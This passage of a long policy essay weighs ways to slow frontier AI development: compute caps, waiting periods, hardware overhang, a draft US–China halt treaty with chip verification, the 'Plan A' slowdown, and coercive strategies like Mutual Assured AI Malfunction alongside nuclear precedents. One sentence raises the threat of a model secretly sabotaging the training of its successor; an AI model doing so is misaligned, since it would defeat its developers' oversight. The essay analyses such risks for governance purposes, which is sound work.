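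That forecast doesn't include a cap, but its equations can describe one. If X is frozen, A keeps growing, but more and more slowly. A freeze therefore causes a considerably longer delay than in the worked example, where methods kept improving 3× a year for as long as the freeze lasted. This result depends on the assumption that experiments are the only input to research, so more or better researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues say plainly. Their estimates are best read as the delay to expect if chips are the real bottleneck.

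A government could also cut research compute below its present level. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, a company whose compute is cut tenfold progresses about six times more slowly than one whose compute is frozen at its old level. That is the median result, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Immediately after the cut, progress falls to a tenth of its former speed, because the company can put only a tenth as many operations into its models. It then partly recovers, because the company keeps the models it has already trained and better methods make each new operation more effective.

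How far it recovers depends on two quantities. Let r be the factor by which the cut slows research on methods, and let β again measure how much harder ideas become to find. The lasting slowdown is

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

N is close to r when β is close to zero, and approaches the full factor of ten when β is very large. For example, if r = 4 and β = 1, N is 6.3, so progress that would take one year on frozen compute takes a little over six years. The simulation may understate the slowdown because it assumes a company never has to train a new model from scratch, which would be very slow with a tenth of the chips.

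### Caps on research compute or waiting periods?

A waiting period restricts what a company may do with its newest model without limiting its chips. Using the AI Futures Model, Lifland estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

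The estimate for the longer wait is generous because Lifland assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into several small ones. Even so, the estimated delay is shorter than the sum of the waits, which Häggström took as the delay, because Lifland assumes that research continues with the previous generation of models during each wait.

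Postponing a training run achieves even less if research continues. Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week delay to pretraining, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, although he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers and agents keep improving its methods during those six weeks, so the training run starts with better ones. Final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research compute, according to felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), so a rule that restricts only those runs leaves most of the research alone. A six-week delay may be much more useful for other purposes, such as security.

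Caps on research compute can slow progress more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Safety research also tends to improve capabilities, so the paper counts it as another 5%, for a total of 10%. For a company that had been using half of its computing power on capabilities, this would be a fivefold cut. Raising the customers' share to 100% would pause development, though companies could still earn money.

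A cap slows progress at once, even when people do most of the research, while a waiting period has a large effect only once AI models drive the research and each generation is much better than the last. The AI Futures Project compared its cap with a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the cap did at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. That is an advantage if extra time is worth more when AI is more capable, because the dangers are clearer then and AI can help with safety research. The rule also delays the point at which a model could secretly sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can easily accept the rule, since they expect it to change very little.

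Caps are probably easier to check than waiting periods, because an auditor mostly has to measure how a company divides its computing power. A company could still evade a cap by paying a customer to generate training data and then buying the data back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor has to decide whether a particular use of a model counts as AI research. Writing a new training method obviously does, but fixing a bug in software that researchers also use is harder to classify. If safety work is exempt, the auditor also has to decide what counts as safety work.

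A government could combine these measures. felipecalerof favours a cap on a company's total research compute, a tax on compute below the cap that rises with use, and a separate limit on single training runs in case someone evades the cap. The government could also add waiting periods, which could begin while auditors are still learning to measure research compute.

Either mechanism gains less time if only one country adopts it. The AI Futures Project puts America's raw lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Without American work to learn from, Chinese developers would advance at roughly half the speed the Americans had. The project therefore expects American limits to gain at most about a year, and international limits to gain years, perhaps decades.

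### Does progress catch up when a limit ends?

Many people object that limits on compute only postpone progress, which then arrives all at once because unused capacity, called overhang, builds up while a limit is in force. If factories keep making chips during a two-year freeze, and available compute would have grown 4× a year, developers can train with 16 times as much compute on the day the freeze ends. Researchers will also have developed two years' worth of more efficient methods that nobody has yet tried in a large training run.

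In the worked example, AGI was 2.8 years away. If developers catch up completely when a two-year freeze ends, effective compute jumps 16-fold almost overnight and AGI still arrives after 2.8 years, so the freeze causes no delay. If they can't catch up, and progress resumes at 12× a year from where it stood, AGI arrives after 3.9 years. The freeze then delays AGI by 1.1 years, which is less than its own length because methods kept improving while it lasted.

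AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a jump can happen only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if developers can make up the lost ground. A limit that stays in place and that nobody evades produces no jump, however many chips accumulate. But a limit could plausibly end suddenly, because a law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government can abandon it out of fear of a foreign rival.

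Whether developers could catch up is less clear. Suppose somebody had paid to train a model the size of GPT-4 in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers with enough money and chips can progress quickly. If it would have been much worse, they have to learn by training successively larger models. AI Impacts leans towards only partial catching up. A company will do a 10^28 FLOP training run better if it did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. Better models also bring in customers, investment, recruits and data, so a capped industry would have less of all of these. It might also not order the chips that are expected to accumulate under the cap.

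That last point is weaker under the caps that people now propose. A rule that reserves most computing power for customers lets revenue and chip production continue, and a company could move the chips serving customers to research as soon as the rule lapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" and worries about it most in long international agreements, whose collapse could cause a very fast burst of progress. A waiting period leaves much less dry tinder. When it ends, companies can immediately use the models they trained in the last few months, but they have no store of idle chips.

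A cap on compute might also make researchers more inventive. Developers who expect more chips every year have less reason to look for methods that need far less compute, and a cap might push them to find some. If those methods also worked at scale, AI could be more advanced when the cap was lifted than it would have been without one. Barnett thinks such a shift in research is plausible, and Z.AI's claim that its GLM-5.4 matches much larger models is a small piece of evidence for it. But companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute already have strong reasons to use it efficiently, and the methods that become newly attractive under a cap are likely to be the ones that work best in small runs. If Gundlach and his colleagues are right about scale, researchers under a cap would be more likely to miss the next big improvement than to find it.

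The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. felipecalerof describes a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which preparation does the most good because the dangerous systems are close enough to study. A six-month pause well before the window mostly delays the same events by six months. If development then accelerates to recover the lost time inside the window, people have less time there than they would have had without a pause. On this view, the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have come too early to help much with the most dangerous systems, and a useful slowdown has to last until AI has passed through the window. As a partial answer, the AI Futures Project argues that early limits give governments practice and make later ones easier to impose.

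The most direct way to prevent a hardware overhang is to limit chip production as well as use, so that there are few unused chips to release when the cap ends. But limiting production would be very expensive, because the same chips serve customers and run scientific software that nobody wants to restrict. felipecalerof doubts that governments would accept the cost of stopping new factories. In their 2040 scenario for an international deal, the AI Futures Project's forecasters suggest "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat intended to stop either side from benefiting from its stockpile if the deal breaks down.

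Raising the cap gradually can buy as much time as a freeze, with fewer drawbacks. If regulators in the worked example let training compute grow 2× a year instead of 4×, AGI would arrive after 3.9 years, the same as with a two-year freeze and no catching up. Developers would keep learning from larger runs, and there would be no sudden jump in compute when a freeze ended. Unused capacity would still build up. By the time AGI arrived, developers could have been using about 15 times as much compute as the cap allowed, so regulators would have to keep raising it slowly afterwards. A tax on research compute allows some of this growth without regulators adjusting it, because companies will pay more as the rewards grow, but for the same reason the tax slows them less each year. Under either measure, better methods keep accumulating.

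## What would an international halt require, and how close is one?

A cap on computing power does not stop researchers from improving their methods, and if only one country adopts it, others can carry on. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to close both gaps. It would ban large training runs, bring nearly all AI chips under inspection, restrict research on better methods, and allow members to act against anyone who breaks the rules. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would run it, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses that need further study, so how the clauses fit together matters more than any single figure.

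### The draft treaty, clause by clause

The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from building models much more capable than those of 2025. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that by mid-2025. Many of these models are open-weight, so nobody can recall them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. People could keep using these models but could not change them much.

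A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, let officials examine its data, and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which costs less than $10,000 at $2 or $3 per chip per hour. A university laboratory might therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature for a fairly cheap experiment, although the technical body could exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

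The training limits would fail if better methods made smaller runs dangerous. The technical body could lower the limits immediately, but only for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep them lower. Existing models are a more pressing problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues were willing to let companies keep running them, because it was not clear that these models could advance AI much by themselves. They added that once models could automate a large part of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Agents at OpenAI now do more work than its human researchers, so models have probably reached that point. If governments adopted the draft unchanged, a company could use its best models for forbidden research while appearing to serve customers.

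The clauses on chips are meant to prevent secret training. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, register it, and move it to a declared site if it was not already at one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any registered chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed, since an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them later. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. These clauses would fail if a government hid some chips or searched for them half-heartedly.

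The research clause covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these staff, track their jobs, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Governments could also pay these staff to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

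This is probably the weakest part of the draft. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention, and about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, far more than inspectors could follow closely. It would often be hard to tell whether a project was improving a medical model or AI in general. AI agents weaken the clause further, because an interviewer can't learn from a researcher what thousands of agents did on somebody else's instructions.

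A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would need to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Soviet Union's veto helped sink the Baruch Plan. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrow challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The draft relies on espionage to make up for the veto. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other surveillance, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That may be as much as two superpowers would accept, but the veto makes formal inspections weakest in the two countries where they matter most.

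A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, and the other members would agree not to treat these as aggression. The council would review each action afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, it could punish a small country but could never rule against the United States or China, which would each have to rely on their own power to deter the other.

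Scher and colleagues believed that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that the treaty could be weakened by more capable AI or by new development methods, especially ones that need much less computing power to train a capable model. They also said that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

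*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides the methods into those a country can use on its own, those that need access to another country's sites, and those that depend on special hardware. A country can find large data centres on its own, because satellites show their buildings, power lines and waste heat, but small clusters are much harder. The table uses the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, who expect a secret trainer to use faster, less precise arithmetic and to get half of each chip's top speed. On Epoch AI's more cautious assumptions, each run would take about three times as long.

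| Unmonitored H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to perform 10^24 operations | How easily others could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | With great difficulty |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably easily |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easily |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because they could pass the limit within days or months and foreign spies might well miss them. In a year, 1,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed. Police can find clusters of this size in their own country by using sales records, electricity bills and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Those methods are of little use to a foreign government if the local police are helping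 to hide the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes this problem as an uneven burden of proof. A country can easily show inspectors a data centre but can't show them that it has no others. The report also describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since inspectors who see enough to rule out forbidden training may also see trade secrets or military work. It still concludes that verification may be workable.

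Counting chips could start straight away. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could have a mechanism that reports its location. This would make many of the visits unnecessary, but the mechanism would need to be secure against owners who want to falsify the location.

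Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. One crude method is to connect them with slow cables. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but would be nearly useless for large-scale training. This would work less well if researchers found ways to train with little communication between chips, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts such research.

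A more precise method is for inspectors to repeat part of the work. The operator declares what its chips are doing, devices on the network record the data going in and out, and inspectors rerun random samples on chips they trust. If the results don't match, the operator may be hiding something. If 1% of the recorded work is forbidden and inspectors rerun 300 samples, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The method depends on a complete record, and inspectors have to allow for small differences in results that arise even when two chips run the same program.

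Engineers are still testing these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which checks work on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo sells such equipment and benefits if the field grows, but even by its account, extending the checks to every large data centre in the United States and China would take much more work. Another start-up, Lucid Computing, is having a government-funded team try to defeat verification tools on racks of H100s, and the team will publish both the failures and the successes.

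Estimates of how long this will take depend on the standard. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that can resist tampering by a capable state. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site and switch off any chips whose use nobody could check. Existing laws are a weak substitute. European, American and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their own models, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

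### Plan A, a slowdown instead of a halt

The best-developed alternative to a halt is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026 as a story about the next fourteen years. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* stresses that this is a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread development that might otherwise take a single year over "maybe a decade or so".

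Plan A controls chips in much the same way as the draft treaty. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. The technology for monitoring these sites would take another one or two years to develop. The two countries would use the chips quite differently than under the treaty.

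| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Banned until the dangers are under control | Allowed below a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research on better methods | Mostly banned | Allowed, but public |
| Main limit | Training compute | Capability of the models |
| Chips outside inspected sites | Legal in groups of up to 16 H100s | None legal, but perhaps 1.5% hidden |
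| Duration | Possibly decades | 11 years from the deal to superintelligence |

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* does include a halt in its story. For about six months in 2029, both countries ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power. After that, companies go on training and selling models. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it for safety research. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, note that the world economy would still roughly double every year. Businesses would find that far easier to accept than a halt lasting decades.

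The most unusual part of Plan A is "total research transparency", under which all AI research would become public. Each government could then see what the other's companies were doing, and independent scientists could check the arguments that a new model was safe. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the attraction as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". American companies would have to give up their trade secrets and much of their lead, which is why dozens of companies catch up with the frontier in the story. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers publishing only part of the research, keeping the methods secret, and banning the research altogether, as MIRI would.

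Transparency also helps anyone who is cheating, because a secret project could use every method that honest researchers published. It could have enough chips, too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China had the equivalent of five million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, the secret project would have the equivalent of 75,000, enough for a frontier training run by today's standards. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would still need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That may be right, since it would be competing with companies that had vastly more chips, but the estimate depends on how much progress is possible on a small cluster with excellent methods, and researchers disagree widely about that.

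The two plans also differ over whether anyone can tell when AI is about to become dangerous. A ceiling on capability works only if evaluators can recognise a dangerous model before a company trains it or soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities, so they limit training compute, a cruder measure that inspectors can check in advance. Under Plan A, an official who was too optimistic or under industry pressure to release a model could let a dangerous one through. The planners accept this risk partly because they expect a complete halt to break down before researchers have made superintelligence safe. Plan A would be easier to negotiate than a halt, but it requires better judgment from the people running it.

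### Can a coalition manage holdouts?

A halt has to cover every country that could build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly all the others to join. Members could buy chips and use AI under supervision. The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and could also impose sanctions and stop them from renting chips in member countries.

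This argument is convincing for a country that makes no advanced chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a holdout's computing power would shrink if it could not replace them. But it would still have the chips it had already bought, and with 10,000 of them it could exceed the treaty's training limit in little more than a day. The coalition would therefore need to find out which chips a holdout owned before the embargo began, and might have to offer something in exchange for them.

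TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to any treaty that treated it as one. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

A large holdout with its own chip industry would be much harder to manage. If China refused to join and made the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s in a year, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations over the following year, nearly 800 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. An embargo on new machines and spare parts would slow Chinese factories, and the gap in computing power could become very wide by the late 2030s. That would be too late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would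 catch up in about a year. China would then lead the field while the coalition's own developers remained halted.

An American refusal would be even worse, since American companies design most of the chips and build the best models. Controlling chips therefore can't replace an agreement between the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues do not claim that it can, so they make both countries founders.

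Even then, one of the founders might leave. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions, and China or the United States could resist far more pressure than North Korea.

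Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they leave out of the draft. Each country could install switches that could permanently shut down the chips in the other's data centres, or the two could put their most important data centres in third countries. New chips could also be designed to stop working without regular approval from several governments. These measures would make leaving the agreement much less attractive, because the country that left would lose the computing power it wanted to use. But they would be hard to accept, since a rival could turn off chips that hospitals and banks depended on. A country with its own chip factories could also make chips without these controls after it left.

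### The arguments for and against a halt

Supporters of a halt point to the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments take strict precautions against much smaller dangers, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every country, so no country can avoid the danger by leaving the work to others. Since nobody can say how much more capable AI must become before it is dangerous, supporters would rather stop too early, and lift the halt if it proves unnecessary, than risk losing control of a superintelligence, from which people may never recover.

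They also think the alternatives leave too little time. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that racing ahead to beat China would leave perhaps a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. Delaying a treaty also makes it harder to enforce, because companies buy more chips and governments may start building secret data centres.

China might have reason to agree to a halt. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that China is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But the same argument gives the United States a reason to refuse, unless its leaders believe winning would not make them safe.

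Opponents can reply that a halt would certainly do harm, while the danger from AI is disputed. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurting companies and investors, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. If AI would have cured diseases sooner, some people would die because of the delay. According to Semafor, critics who want faster progress dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Even a 10% chance is enough for supporters' argument, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million has little reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

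Others object to the surveillance. After some readers called the chip tracking in Plan A a "global panopticon", Alexander defended it in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. His case is good for large data centres, because governments already inspect many kinds of industrial site. The objection is stronger against the draft treaty's research clause, which would require governments to monitor the careers of individual scientists.

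Supporters find it hardest to answer the objection that a treaty might stop only the governments that comply with it. If the United States or China halted while the other secretly continued, the first superintelligence would belong to a government that had lied to get it and had probably done little safety work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of such a project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Their best reply is that a secret project would be much smaller than today's open race, so it would advance more slowly and the other side would have more time to find it. That reply depends on effective inspections, which need tools that do not yet work at scale.

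### Where governments stand in December 2026

Scher and colleagues describe how governments could reach their proposed treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration, promising not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and researching verification. They would then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other before large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits. The two governments have partly taken the first steps.

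The main progress came during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US and China set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for incidents involving AI. Despite its name, the dialogue need not be about AI that surpasses people, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general and had used it in a speech to the United Nations earlier that month. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

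According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The draft treaty would set up the kind of international authority that Kratsios rules out. China's position is easier to reconcile with a treaty, but Xi risks little by calling for safeguards that the United States has already refused, and his government has not offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help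 keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)). That extends a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrict how capable companies make AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the issues left unresolved, and the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese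 companies took effect the same day.

Some Americans want a halt without waiting for China. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress to override his veto. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders about the danger to humanity. Even a complete victory in Congress or in court would bind only developers within reach of American law, so it would probably delay powerful AI by a year at most. But an American ban could also make it easier to ask China for one.

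Researchers and officials could prepare for a treaty before leaders want one. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security studies, reports that the two sides have published work on what each means by common AI terms. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to develop ways to verify them. Neither government would have to commit to a halt to do this. If their leaders later wanted one, they could start inspections without first spending a year or two developing the tools.

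## Can a rival be stopped without its consent?

If the United States and China cannot agree on limits, each can accept the other's progress or try to stop it with sanctions, sabotage or military force. Governments have tried all three against nuclear programmes, so there is a record of how much time coercion gains. Most of that record concerns countries much weaker than their attackers, and neither China nor the United States is much weaker than the other.

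### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others with AI before it could succeed. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could gain by starting a nuclear war.

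Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival has reason to stop an AI project because the project's owner might become able to disarm every other country, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They think the rival also has the means, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not any government has adopted it as a policy.

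"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder for stopping a rival's AI project, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it covertly, attack it openly with cyberweapons, strike its data centres and the power stations that supply them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, the paper recommends that states explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to be reassured. States would keep developing AI at a similar pace rather than halt, so MAIM would delay superintelligence only while rivals objected to it and were willing to act.

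The historical evidence that states will act is mixed. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways of stopping China's nuclear programme, including air strikes, and approached the Soviet Union about helping. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a frontier AI developer to slow it down, although successful covert sabotage might never become public. For now, MAIM is better described as a prediction than as the default.

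### Would the threat work?

A state can only stop a project it knows about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. The second mistake has a precedent in the 2003 US invasion of Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already ended.

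Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information, and that spies can learn a lot from a company's staff and computers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agrees about American companies, and in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) he assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all of them. Chinese projects may be harder to see. His team worked through a scenario in which the Communist Party hides one under a hydroelectric power station.

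Kokotajlo also makes an argument that helps MAIM. A small hidden project is a serious threat only if AI can advance very quickly on few chips. If it can, the big companies, with vastly more chips, would probably reach superintelligence within months. The most dangerous projects are therefore likely to be the large ones that everybody can find.

The trigger for an attack is harder to define. Peter Wildeford points out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI offers no red line as clear as a missile launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about recursive self-improvement, which has no obvious starting point. Amodei describes it as a spectrum, from routine help in writing code to models that build their successors without human involvement. Agents at OpenAI already do more work than its human researchers, and no rival government has treated this as a reason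 to attack.

Supporters reply that vague threats can still deter. The United States has never said exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, and the uncertainty may make China more cautious. But China would know that it was crossing a line by invading, whereas an AI company takes hundreds of small steps, none of which looks worth a war. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines should come earlier and be easier to observe. That would give a rival time to respond, but it would also mean threatening force over work that looks much less dangerous.

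MAIM also works only if attacks are cheaper than defence. This is true of individual data centres, which cost billions of dollars and depend on outside power. During the Middle East war in March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so even a country far weaker than China can do this. Stopping a whole national effort is much harder. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can resume the work elsewhere, and an attack does not destroy the methods they have learned. The United States and China each have many data centres, and either could disperse or protect its most important ones. An attacker would have to destroy a large share of the chips, or the factories that make them, to delay a rival by more than a few months.

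The most serious doubt is that MAIM could lead to escalation. Under MAD, a country deters attack by threatening to retaliate, but under MAIM it may have to strike a country that has not attacked anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), think such threats could make a crisis more dangerous. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each might see an attack on its data centres as the start of a larger war.

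A nuclear power does not always respond to a serious attack with nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia responded only with conventional weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and nobody knows how China or America would react to such an attack in peacetime.

Supporters can answer that refusing to plan for coercion does not remove the danger. Kokotajlo imagines President Putin worrying that American AI might at any moment invent a way to neutralise Russia's nuclear weapons. A leader in that position might attack whether or not anyone had written a doctrine, in which case agreed rules for limited sabotage would be better than improvisation. This is a good argument for discussing red lines and keeping data centres away from cities. It is a weaker argument for relying on sabotage, because publishing a doctrine might also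 persuade governments that attacking a data centre is normal.

### What force has done to nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack looked like a complete success because it took minutes, Israel lost no aircraft, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

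Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that international inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to use that way. Before the attack, the nuclear programme lacked direction and firm political support. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein gave it much more money and staff and moved it towards secret uranium enrichment. When the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991, Iraq was much closer to a bomb than it had been in 1981.

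Defenders of the strike can fairly reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later and that Saddam might have pursued one anyway, and we cannot know what would have happened without the attack. But Israel did not prevent an Iraqi bomb by destroying the reactor. Iraq's defeat in a large war and the years of intrusive inspections that followed did much more to prevent one.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 worked better. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the plant. Syria had apparently depended on North Korean help, and civil war broke out there less than four years later. Force gains the most time against a country that can't replace what it loses. China can build data centres quickly, but it would have much more trouble replacing advanced chips.

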